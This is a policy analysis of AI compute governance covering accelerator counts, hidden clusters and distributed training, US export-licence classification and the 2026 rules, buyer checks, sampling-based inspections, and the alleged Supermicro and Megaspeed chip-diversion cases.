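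### Comparing production with known sites

Colossus 1 has about 0.8 H100-equivalents per kilowatt of IT power, and Colossus 2 has about 1.2. At one per kilowatt, the 99 sites would have about 16 million H100-equivalents. If that is 46% of the world's total, the total is about 35 million, and 19 million are at other sites. Across Epoch AI's interval, the number at other sites would range from 4 million to 37 million.

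There are many innocent explanations for such a gap:

- Accelerators take time to ship and install. Epoch AI assumes one quarter between sale and use. If Nvidia makes 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, nearly six million could be on their way at any time.
- Designers hold unsold stock.
- Small sites are easy to miss. A 20-megawatt hall can hold about 9,300 Blackwell accelerators, so a hundred of them would hold nearly a million.
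- Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024.
- Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious external fans, although one can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips.
- Some accelerators have broken down, or their owners have retired them.

Some chips may also have been diverted, but the gap is too uncertain to reveal this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Even one million is small compared with the difference between 4 million and 37 million.

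The comparison works better for a single owner. Suppose a neocloud has bought 60,000 Blackwell accelerators, and its only known site has 86 megawatts of IT power, enough for 40,000. Delivery notes show that 8,000 arrived last month and are still in crates. Another 6,000 are in a leased hall, and 2,000 are spares or under repair. That leaves 4,000 unaccounted for. But if the site's power figure is off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the site could hold anywhere from about 29,000 to 56,000 accelerators. The remaining 4,000 may therefore be there too, and only a check of serial numbers could confirm it.

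An investigator also has to check that the two counts are independent. Epoch AI based its estimate of how many accelerators xAI owned on its analysis of xAI's data centres, so comparing the estimate with that analysis would always show a good match.

### Whether a large cluster can be hidden

Epoch AI argues that large data centres are hard to hide because of their cooling equipment. Scher and colleagues think that sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can generally be identified by their size, substations and heat. An owner could bury the power lines, but satellite images would probably show the digging. A government could also disguise a data centre as another site that uses a lot of power, such as an aluminium smelter, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every smelter.

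This seems right for a site like Colossus 2, but 10,000 H100-equivalents is probably too low a threshold. That many H100s need about 14.5 megawatts of IT power, while about 4,000 Blackwell accelerators provide the same computing power with only about 8.5 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of around 500 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts, most of which would not be used for AI. They calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and doubt that anyone could find such a site from its power use. If energy efficiency keeps improving by a factor of 1.6 a year, that much computing power will need only about 1.5 megawatts three years later.

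Small sites matter more if developers can train one large model across many of them. With newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their results, so the connections between them can be much slower than those inside a single cluster.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates a developer trying to avoid a strict international agreement. Each site can have at most 16 H100-equivalents, the limit above which Scher and colleagues would require registration. Sixteen H100s need about 23 kilowatts, far too little for a site's power use to stand out. The developer has ordinary internet connections and up to two years.

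| Operations used in training | Rule with this threshold | Cost of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Ban proposed by Scher and colleagues | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | $31 million |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | $3.8 billion |

For a training run of 10²⁵ operations, spreading the hardware out costs about three times as much as keeping it together. Rahman concedes that the extra cost is not worth paying today. The EU and Californian laws impose duties such as safety testing and disclosure but do not forbid the training. Few companies would therefore have much reason to hide it, though that could change under a ban.

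The simulation also overstates how useful the largest runs would be. A small site doesn't have enough memory for a very large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one for much longer than is efficient. By Rahman's own adjustment, the $3.8 billion run would produce a model only as good as one trained efficiently with about a fifth of the operations. That smaller number is less than a third of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-5, released in 2025. Rahman's claim that distributed training could match current frontier models therefore looks too strong.

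Nobody has tested these methods at 10²⁶ operations. The largest published run of this type used about 4.8 × 10²³, roughly 1/200 as many, and several of the simulator's main assumptions come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model. The result for 10²⁴ operations is much easier to believe, because that is only about twice the size of the largest published run.

Rahman expects internet monitoring to be of little use. He has more confidence in tracking chips, rewarding whistleblowers, inspecting sites at short notice and investigating suspicious purchases. Regulators could also limit the total memory of an unregistered cluster, which he estimates would raise the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run by about half. The developer would then need more sites and staff, and any of the staff might report the run.

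Even the $3.8 billion run would need only about 75,000 H100s, fewer than the lowest estimate of how many smugglers have already taken into China and about 0.2% of a world total of 35 million H100-equivalents. Comparing production with known sites could not detect a shortfall that small, so a regulator would have to track individual accelerators through a register.

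## Deciding whether a sale needs an export licence, and checking the buyer

The easiest time to find out where an accelerator is going is before it ships. US law gives that job to the companies that move the hardware, through a licensing system run by BIS. The system covers exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. Before any of these, the company has to work through six steps:

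1. Classify the item.
2. Look up the rules for the destination.
3. Identify the buyer, the end user and their ultimate parent companies.
4. Establish what they will use the item for.
5. Check whether an exception applies.
6. Keep the records.

The destination, the buyer and the use can each create a licence requirement on their own. For example, a sale to Germany normally needs no licence, but a sale to a Chinese company's German subsidiary does.

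### Classifying a chip and a server

The US control list puts powerful AI chips in class 3A090, and boards and computers that contain them in class 4A090. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under 3A090.a, the strictest part of the class. So does a data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 if its performance density is at least 5.92:

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the logic dies in square millimetres

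Without the density test, a designer could keep each chip's TPP under 4,800 by making smaller chips, and buyers could install more of them. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 on a 300-square-millimetre die has a density of 6.7 and falls under 3A090.a. On a 700-square-millimetre die, its density would be 2.9 and it would fall outside the class altogether.

Nvidia's H20, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, also falls just below the limits of 2,400 and 3.2 in 3A090.b, which covers weaker chips. The US government still stopped its sale to China by notifying Nvidia directly, so a chip's class doesn't always settle whether it needs a licence.

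The table classifies two complete machines.

| | Eight-H200 server | GB200 NVL72 rack |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second, per accelerator | 1,979 trillion | 5,000 trillion |
| TPP per accelerator | 15,832 | 40,000 |
| Logic die area per accelerator | 814 mm² | About 1,600 mm² |
| Performance density | 19.4 | About 25 |
| Class of the accelerator | 3A090.a | 3A090.a |
| Class of the machine | 4A090.a | 4A090.a |
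| Memory bandwidth per accelerator | 4,800 GB/s | 8,000 GB/s |
| TPP of the whole machine | About 127,000 | 2,880,000 |

A machine falls under 4A090.a if any chip in it meets the thresholds in 3A090.a, so a server with a single H200 would have the same classification as the rack.

Servers with encryption features can fall under 5A002.z or 5A992.z, which carry the same AI-chip controls as 4A090. An official who searched export declarations only for 4A090 would miss them.

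### Servers built outside the United States

A server can fall under US export law even if it never enters the United States. TSMC makes Nvidia's dies in Taiwan, but it uses American equipment and software, and the foreign direct product rule extends US law to certain goods made that way. A 3A090 chip covered by this rule stays covered after a manufacturer builds it into a foreign-made board or server, according to National Law Review (2026).

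Suppose a Taiwanese factory mounts the chips on boards, a Mexican factory builds the boards into servers, and a Singaporean reseller sells the servers to a Malaysian cloud company. The last sale is a reexport under US law, so the reseller may need a licence from the US government.

Foreign-made goods with only a little controlled American content are often exempt. National Law Review warns that sellers can't rely on this exemption if they know the goods are going to a data centre whose use the November 2026 rule restricts.

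### The destination and the November 2026 rule

Before November 2026, sales to about 40 countries already needed a licence, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The United States puts these countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 because of concerns about national security and missile technology, and because of arms embargoes.

The November 2026 rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It is already binding, although BIS could still change it after comments close on 19 January 2027. Shipments in transit on 19 November can follow the old rules if they arrive within 30 days, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Following an executive order, the rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI", which matters when searching the text.

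Sales to the five countries don't need this licence if the final recipient or end user, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. The exporter must instead report each sale to BIS by the first business day of the following month. The report includes the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Together, the licences and these reports should give BIS a fairly complete list of lawful deliveries to the five countries from now on.

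The rule also formally ended the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The Diffusion Rule would have required licences worldwide, sorted countries into tiers and controlled the weights of some AI models (the numbers a model learns in training). BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and it never did. Ending the Diffusion Rule also removed several licence exceptions, so a compliance manual that relies on "Artificial Intelligence Authorization" or "Low Processing Performance" is out of date.

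Holland & Knight's summary of the November rule lists the United Arab Emirates (UAE) among the countries with new licence requirements, but the summary that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published in the Federal Register names only the other five. This is probably because the UAE requirement already existed. In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE out of group D:4 and into the trusted group A:5 but kept the licence requirement for AI chips, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*. An exporter should assume that the requirement still applies.

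An exception applies if the final recipient and all end users are on an approved list, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder*. The list includes UAE government agencies, eight American companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI, and two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42. The Emirati companies' approval ends on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts.

The table applies these rules to some hypothetical sales. It assumes that the planned use doesn't create a separate licence requirement.

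| Item and origin | Buyer | Destination | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 servers | German company | Germany | No licence |
| H200 servers | German subsidiary of a Chinese company | Germany | Licence, presumed denial |
| GB200 racks | Malaysian company | Malaysia | Licence, case-by-case review |
| GB200 racks | CoreWeave | Malaysia | No licence, monthly report |
| GB200 racks | CoreWeave | UAE | Licence |
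| GB200 racks | Microsoft | UAE | No licence if all end users are approved |
| H200 servers from the US | Chinese company | China | Licence, case-by-case review under conditions |
| H200 servers from Mexico | Chinese company | China | Licence, presumed denial |
| GB200 racks | Chinese company | China | Licence, presumed denial |

### Exports to China under the January 2026 rule

Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse licences to export chips like the H200 to China. Under a rule of 15 January, published in the Federal Register (2026), it reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well under both limits. BIS seems to have set them to fit AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second.

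The accelerator in a GB200 rack exceeds both limits. The item to classify is the whole package, which has a TPP of 40,000. Counting its two dies separately would give each a TPP of 20,000 and a bandwidth of 4,000, and both numbers would appear to qualify.

The case-by-case policy covers only exports from the United States to end users in China or Macau. Most H200s come from Taiwan, so a seller has to bring them into the United States first to qualify. A Chinese company could get a case-by-case review for chips going to its data centre in Shanghai, but BIS would presume denial for the same chips going to its data centre in Frankfurt.

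The applicant also has to meet several conditions:

- **Supply:** The exports can't delay orders from American customers or take up foundry capacity needed for them.
- **Volume:** Exports to China and Macau can be at most 50% of what US customers have received for use in the United States.
- **Testing:** An independent American laboratory must check every shipment in the United States before export, though it can test a sample that it chooses itself.
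- **Users:** The chips can't go to military users, and the applicant must list intended cloud customers from China and seven other places.
- **Security:** The applicant must describe the recipient's physical security and customer checks.

BIS's explanation of the rule states the volume condition in units, while the legal text states it in TPP. Both give the same limit for a single model, because every unit has the same TPP. If American customers had received a million H200s, either version would allow 500,000 for China.

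The two versions could differ for an application that covers several models. Suppose American customers have received 100,000 chips with a TPP of 20,000 and 100,000 with a TPP of 10,000. If BIS counts units of each product, the limit is 50,000 of each. If it adds the models' TPP together, the limit is 1.5 billion TPP, which would allow 75,000 of the more powerful chip and none of the other.

The number of chips that American customers have received for domestic use may be hard to calculate. An OEM applying for a licence would need Nvidia's sales figures, and Nvidia might have to ask OEMs which servers stayed in the United States.

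The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) reports that the United States has allowed limited H200 shipments to China under licence, but gives no quantity. The 50% limit sets only a maximum, and a licensed sale may never take place. The exporter must give BIS a laboratory certificate before each export, so those certificates and the export declarations would be much better evidence of deliveries.

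### Checking the buyer

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company asks an OEM for 500 servers with eight H200s each. At $400,000 per server, the order is worth $200 million. The OEM's compliance officer needs to check who owns the company, whether it has a real business and whether it can use 4,000 accelerators.

To check ownership, the officer should trace the buyer through company registers and shareholder lists to its ultimate parent. If that parent is headquartered in Shenzhen, BIS will presume denial even though the buyer is Malaysian. The officer should also check who is paying because, according to Holland & Knight, BIS claims that its older controls always covered sales in which a Chinese company was the indirect purchaser. Morrison Foerster call some of BIS's claims about past deals contestable, but few sellers will want to test them in court.

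The officer also has to check the buyer's owners against the Entity List, a US list of companies and people that face extra export restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* extends those restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed entities. If one listed company owns 30% of the buyer and another owns 25%, the restrictions apply to the buyer because the combined stake is 55%.

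BIS suspended this ownership rule until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025), so the officer needs to confirm whether BIS has extended the suspension. Even if it has, a buyer that is 55% owned by listed companies deserves a much closer look.

The officer can check the buyer's business history by asking when the company was founded, what data centres it has run and who its customers are. A six-month-old company may be a genuine start-up, but someone must have agreed to finance a $200 million order, and the officer can ask the lender to confirm the financing.

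Electricity provides a more objective check. At the DGX H100's maximum of 10.2 kilowatts per server, plus 14% for other computing equipment, the order needs:

500 × 10.2 kW × 1.14 = about 5.8 megawatts of IT power

If the buyer's only lease is for a 3-megawatt hall, it can run about 258 of the servers at full power. The buyer may have a second hall or be waiting for an expansion, but it should be able to show the contract. Otherwise the OEM could license and ship 258 servers now and hold the other 242 until the buyer has somewhere to put them.

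Other warning signs include:

- The delivery address belongs to a freight forwarder or a small office.
- The buyer declines installation, training or warranty service.
- An unrelated company pays.
- The buyer wants delivery months before its data centre opens.
- The data centre won't explain how it checks its own customers.

None of these proves diversion. The officer should try to resolve each one with evidence from someone other than the buyer, such as the landlord or the power company, because a dishonest buyer will readily sign a promise not to resell.

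The last sign has particular legal weight because Holland & Knight reads the November rule as presuming that the exporter knows of a restricted use if the data centre can't or won't provide enough information about its customer checks. The restricted use is supplying large amounts of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. An exporter that knows of such a use needs a licence whatever country the data centre is in.

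### Which firm is responsible

The company making an export, reexport or transfer is responsible for getting the licence, but another company often has the necessary information.

| Company | Typical responsibility | What it usually knows |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Licences for its own exports | TPP, density and bandwidth of the chip |
| OEM | Licences for the servers it exports | Accelerators in each server, direct buyer |
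| Distributor or reseller | Licences for its reexports and transfers | Next buyer, often the final customer |
| Data-centre operator | Permission for a restricted change of use | Available power, tenants, cloud customers |

In the Malaysian example, the OEM needs the designer's figures to classify the servers and the data-centre operator's records to establish how they will be used. If the OEM sells to a Singapore distributor without naming a final customer, its licence may cover only the delivery to Singapore. The distributor would then need another licence to send them on to Malaysia.

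Sales inside the United States are a weak point in export controls. An OEM in Texas that sells servers to a company in Texas has not exported anything. If that company later ships them to Malaysia, it becomes the exporter and has to decide whether it needs a licence. The OEM still breaks US law if it knows that the buyer plans an illegal export, and "knowledge" legally includes deliberately ignoring strong evidence.

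Under the November rule, a seller that ships to a data centre without a licence must also warn the recipient that a later change to a restricted use needs BIS's permission.

The officer should also check exceptions separately for each reason a licence is needed. For the five newly added countries, License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing is still available in some circumstances, which can help an OEM that sends accelerators to a factory in Malaysia. No exceptions currently apply to the new data-centre restriction.

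Exporters generally have to keep records for five years. For this order, the file should contain the TPP calculation, ownership documents, the lease, evidence of available power, the licence and the serial numbers shipped. It should also record how the officer resolved each warning sign, because investigators may ask about that years later.

### The case for country licences and the objections

Before the November rule, an exporter could send accelerators to a Malaysian company without a licence unless it knew that the company had a Chinese parent or that the sale involved another restricted use or user. BIS might learn of the sale only after the hardware had disappeared. The licence requirement lets BIS examine the buyer first and refuse the sale. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS chose the five countries because it considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable,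 and that the government can add others.

The Tech Portal reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years and runs data centres in Malaysia. That would be about 120,000 accelerators at $40,000 each. Megaspeed denies diverting any to China. It would now need a licence for further deliveries to Singapore or Malaysia, so BIS could ask about its owners and customers before each one.

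Country licences also put pressure on governments. BIS considers a country's export controls and its cooperation on enforcement when reviewing applications, and has threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. Shortly before BIS released the rule, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. If Malaysia shares those figures, BIS could compare them with its own licences and monthly reports.

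Cloud companies in the five countries can fairly object that a Malaysian company, for example, must wait for a licence while an American competitor in the same business park can receive identical servers without one. The exception also gives smugglers a reason to set up a company that appears to be headquartered in the United States, so the exporter has to check American buyers carefully too.

Smugglers may also move to countries the rule doesn't cover. This is probably the strongest practical objection, since setting up a company in a new country is much quicker than changing a federal regulation. The Tech Portal notes that earlier press reports had said the rule was likely to cover Norway and South Africa, but neither is in Bloomberg's account of the final version. The power to add countries helps only if BIS notices the new route in time.

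Nvidia lobbied against the rule, arguing that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States. For example, foreign customers could turn to Chinese suppliers. That risk seems limited while Huawei's output is so far below Nvidia's, but it will grow if Huawei gets more memory and better factories.

In April 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the AI Diffusion Rule complex and partly impractical (SIA, 2025). The November rule partly addresses this by requiring destination licences for specific countries instead of the whole world. However, exporters now have to examine data centres' customers everywhere, which may be more work than looking up a country's tier.

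The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale question whether BIS has authority to regulate remote computing services, because BIS previously advised that these services were outside its rules. The five country licences cover physical shipments, so they would be easier to defend than the data-centre restriction.

The rule could change for political reasons before a court changes it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale take this as a sign of disagreement within the government. An exporter planning deliveries over several years should therefore recheck the rules before each shipment, even if the buyer and the hardware haven't changed.

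## Inspecting hardware after delivery

A licence and its paperwork list where hardware is supposed to go, but someone usually has to visit to find out where it went. In one recent case, US prosecutors allege that a server maker's audit counted 2,107 units after the real servers had gone to China. In another, Nvidia says a customer seemed unwilling to let Nvidia's staff examine some boxes.

### Who may inspect

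| Inspector | Authority | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| BIS officer | US export law and licence conditions | Needs the host country's agreement abroad |
| Local customs or trade officer | The country's own law | May have no duty to enforce US rules |
| Server maker | Sales contract or warranty | Wants the buyer's next order |
| Chip designer | Partner agreement, control over future supply | Often has no contract with the owner |
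| Independent auditor | Contract with whoever hires it | Can check only what the contract allows |
| Lender or landlord | Loan agreement or lease | May not care who uses the hardware |

BIS special agents are US law-enforcement officers who investigate illegal exports, according to an affidavit on the Justice Department's website. They have no police powers in Malaysia, for example, so a visit there depends on the government's consent and the owner's cooperation. BIS can still respond to a refusal by rejecting licence applications or putting the company on its Unverified List, which makes later exports to it harder.

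A chip designer or server maker can enforce inspections by threatening to stop supplying the buyer. This works well only if the buyer still wants more chips. The server maker loses revenue if a large customer fails an inspection, so its inspectors shouldn't report to the sales department.

### What each check proves

| Check | What it proves | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Closed box | A box with the right label is there | The contents |
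| Serial number on the server | The label matches the delivery record | The label may belong to another machine |
| Open server | It contains parts that look right | The parts may not work |
| Running server | It works and reports its accelerators | The software may report false information |
| Test with the inspector's own software | The accelerators perform like the declared model | They may come from another delivery |
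| The same test, plus identifiers matched to factory records | The delivered accelerators are there today | They may leave tomorrow |

For the performance test, the inspector runs a calculation with a known answer and times it. An H200 should have 141 gigabytes of memory and finish much sooner than an older or cheaper chip. The pass mark should be based on tests of genuine H200s rather than the advertised speed, which accelerators rarely reach.

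A power meter provides a cruder check. An eight-accelerator H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts under load, while a non-working one draws almost nothing. Neither test is possible on a boxed server, so the inspector has to get some unpacked and connected. Cryptographic attestation can make the identity check much stronger, but it also needs a running chip.

### How many servers to check

Checking every server is slow, so inspectors usually take a random sample. If a share *p* of the servers is missing and the inspector checks *n* of them, then:

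chance of finding a gap ≈ 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 10% of the servers are missing and the inspector checks 29, the chance that all 29 are genuine is 0.9²⁹, or about 5%. The inspector therefore has about a 95% chance of detecting at least one missing server. The formula slightly overstates the number of checks needed for a small stock, because the inspector never picks the same server twice. The table corrects for this and assumes a delivery of 2,107 servers.

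| Servers missing | Share | Random checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,054 | 50% | 5 |
| 211 | 10% | 29 |
| 105 | 5% | 58 |
| 21 | 1% | About 280 |
| 1 | 0.05% | 2,002 |

Even after 29 good results, up to about 10% of the servers could still be missing. That would be 211 servers with 1,688 accelerators, worth about $84 million at $400,000 per server.

This calculation assumes that each check shows whether the unit is genuine. Suppose 10% of the servers have been replaced with substitutes, and the inspector recognises a substitute only half the time. Twenty-nine checks then have a 77% chance of finding one, and the inspector needs 59 checks for a 95% chance. If the inspector looks only at labels and can't recognise substitutes at all, checking all 2,107 servers would not find any.

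The inspector should select servers by drawing serial numbers at random from the maker's shipping list, not from the servers on display, and should announce them only on arrival. If a selected server is unavailable, it counts as missing until the owner accounts for it. Replacing it with a more convenient one would mean the sample was no longer random. If the stock is in several buildings, separate teams should visit them on the same day so that nobody counts a server twice.

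If a server is missing because it is being repaired or has been moved, the owner should be able to show the inspector a return note or the server at its new address.

### The Supermicro case

The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* is the main public account of the charges. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro who was then on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker.

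Prosecutors allege that the three arranged for a South-East Asian company, referred to as Company-1, to order about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 as the supposed end user. They allege that at least $510 million of these servers went to China without a licence between late April and mid-May 2025. That figure covers only those few weeks, so the total sent to China could be anywhere from $510 million to $2.5 billion.

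Supermicro's compliance team audited Company-1 in August 2025. *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Sun told Liaw in a message that the audit had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Prosecutors allege that the inspectors were looking at non-working units, and that Sun used some of the same units for a Commerce Department check in December. According to Gerut, the indictment also claims that Supermicro's compliance worker was off site during the August audit.

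If this is true, a larger sample would have made no difference. With all the real servers gone, a performance test on any one unit would have revealed the problem.

The count may also have been too low for the orders. At $400,000 each, 2,107 servers would be worth about $843 million, a third of $2.5 billion. Some of the orders came after August and some models cost more, so this doesn't prove a shortfall. But an auditor should always compare the count with the sales ledger and ask where any missing servers are.

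*Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. The four counts were conspiring to break export controls, smuggling, defrauding the US government and obstructing justice, according to 聯合新聞網. *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026) dates his plea agreement to 12 November and says he must testify if prosecutors ask. The court will sentence him on 8 September 2027.

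Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported at the time that his trial would begin on 2 November, but EconoTimes now gives 3 May 2027 as his next court date. Chang remains at large. Sun's plea establishes only his own guilt, and the allegations against Liaw and Chang are unproven.

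Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro. The company told AP that the alleged conduct broke its policies, and later said its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. Singapore is investigating possible false declarations in server purchases. Its Home Affairs Ministry complained in November that Supermicro had cooperated only to a limited extent, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*. Supermicro says it has been responsive.

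### Megaspeed

The Singapore cloud company Megaspeed rents space in Malaysian data centres through its subsidiary Speedmatrix, according to The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*. Inspectors therefore need permission from Megaspeed as well as the landlords to examine the machines.

Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia teams had visited the Malaysian sites and found nothing to support the diversion claims, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks*. Some equipment was still in boxes, awaiting installation. Nvidia's general counsel stopped shipments after learning that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the team examine some of those boxes. The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026) dates the end of supply to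 June 2025.

The two parts of this account are compatible, but together they make the visits much less reassuring. If a customer has 1,000 servers, with 800 running and 200 in boxes that inspectors can't open, even a perfect check of the 800 provides no information about the other 200. An accurate report would list 800 servers as present and 200 as unverified. The phrase "no evidence of diversion" sounds as if it covers all 1,000.

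Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia Executives Face Senate Scrutiny Over Megaspeed Chip Sales*. It has not been publicly charged. The Commerce Department began examining the company in 2024 and the case later moved to the Justice Department, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). That account relies mostly on press reports citing unnamed officials.

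Singapore suspects that servers declared as exports to Malaysia went elsewhere. Malaysia is investigating whether Speedmatrix re-exported chips illegally. Speedmatrix needed no permit to import the chips, but since July 2025 anyone sending powerful US AI chips out of Malaysia or through it has needed a permit. The two governments could compare their records. If Singapore's declarations listed 1,000 servers for Speedmatrix and Malaysian customs recorded only 800 arriving, investigators would know that 200 had gone missing before reaching a data centre. If all 1,000 arrived, they would need to look for later exports from Malaysia.

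*‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has admitted that some Nvidia chips ended up in China, though he says the company did not know. At the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on 3 December, its chairman, Tim Scott, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all related records, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). Huang has 30 days to answer further written questions, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to testify on 17 December.

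### Who could have noticed what, and when

The table combines reported events with warnings that each company or agency would probably have had if the allegations are true.

| Company or agency | Possible warning | When |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | Company-1's orders grew very quickly | From 2024 |
| Commerce Department | It already had suspicions about Megaspeed | 2024 |
| Shipping company | Servers went on to China | By May 2025 |
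| Nvidia | Megaspeed resisted an inspection | June 2025 |
| Warehouse owner | Expensive servers sat in storage | By August 2025 |
| Supermicro and Nvidia | Few repair requests came from a large customer | During 2025 |

Supermicro had the clearest warning. Company-1 was its 11th-largest customer in the 2024 financial year, with purchases of $99.7 million, according to Gerut. The servers allegedly diverted in the spring of 2025 were worth $510 million, about five times as much.

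*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports that the compliance team put shipments on hold and started audits as the orders grew. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. This suggests that giving the team the final say over shipments would have helped more than another warning system.

A call to a landlord or power company might also have helped. At $400,000 each, $2.5 billion would buy 6,250 servers. If each drew the H100 server's maximum power, and other computing equipment added 14%, they would need about 73 megawatts of IT power. Few buildings in South-East Asia can supply that much, so Company-1 should have been able to name those it was using. Prosecutors allege that some of its documents were false, so confirmation needs to come directly from the landlord.

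Repair requests are weaker evidence. If 3% of accelerators needed replacing each year, 2,107 eight-accelerator servers would produce about 500 claims a year. Nvidia told AP that it does not service diverted systems, so a lack of claims could be a sign of diversion. The customer could say that its servers were still in boxes, but at an assumed rent of $2 an hour for each accelerator, leaving them all idle would cost about $24 million a month. After two or three months, an inspector should ask to see the construction schedule for the hall meant to house them.

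The timing of orders is another clue. The AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect in mid-May 2025. Liaw allegedly urged a Company-1 executive to hurry before the deadline, and HeadTopics reports that Megaspeed's purchases also surged in the six weeks before it. Honest buyers had the same reason to hurry, so a surge justifies an inspection but doesn't prove wrongdoing.

It is less clear what Nvidia knew about Megaspeed and when. Huang testified that he learned of a US investigation sometime in 2024, according to HeadTopics. Senator Mike Rounds said Commerce asked for sales records in May 2025, a month before Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed. A Republican senator has demanded the letters between Commerce and Nvidia, which may settle the question.

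In the Supermicro case, even a good inspection in August 2025 would have come three months after the alleged diversion. It might still have stopped the next orders, which Liaw allegedly placed within days. A server maker can limit its losses by delivering in batches and requiring the buyer to show each batch running before shipping the next. If each batch were worth $50 million, a buyer who diverted the first would not receive a second.

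### How much hardware smugglers have diverted

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Cases that have reached prosecutors account for only part of this. The table assumes eight accelerators and $400,000 per server.

| Case | Allegation | Approximate accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro, spring 2025 | $510 million diverted | 10,200 |
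| California man charged in autumn 2026 | $300 million of servers sent to China | 6,000 |
| Keelung, Taiwan | 74 of 130 B300 servers entered China | 592 |

These add up to about 16,800 accelerators, or 17% of the low estimate and 1.7% of the high one. If all of Company-1's $2.5 billion of servers reached China, the total would rise to about 56,600. The comparison is rough because Scher and colleagues count H100s, while some of these servers held B200s or B300s, which each have more than twice an H100's computing power.

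EconoTimes counts 14 defendants in five US prosecutions, which have produced some guilty pleas and judgments. In one prosecution, a judge excluded key evidence. Other cases don't allege a delivery. In the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, for example, the three defendants allegedly tried to buy chips from a California company and send them to China through Thailand. Such cases concern attempted smuggling, so they don't belong in a count of diverted accelerators.

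Prosecutions are a poor basis for estimating how much hardware is smuggled, because nobody knows what share of smugglers get caught. Random inspections would be much better. Suppose inspectors chose 1,000 servers at random from the 50,000 delivered to a country and couldn't find 20 of them. The best estimate would be that 2% of all the servers delivered, or 1,000, were missing, with a 95% range of roughly 650 to 1,550. The true range would be wider because servers from one delivery tend to disappear together, so inspectors should spread the sample over many buyers. Inspecting only suspicious buyers would catch more smugglers per visit but would greatly overstate the national rate.

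### Inspectors and sites

The number of officers needed depends on how long each server takes to check. If two officers need 20 minutes for a running server, they can check 29 in about ten hours and 280 in 93 hours. If unpacking and connecting a boxed server takes three hours, 29 servers take 87 hours. A one-week visit is therefore long enough to check 29 servers in a working data centre, but not in a warehouse where they are still boxed.

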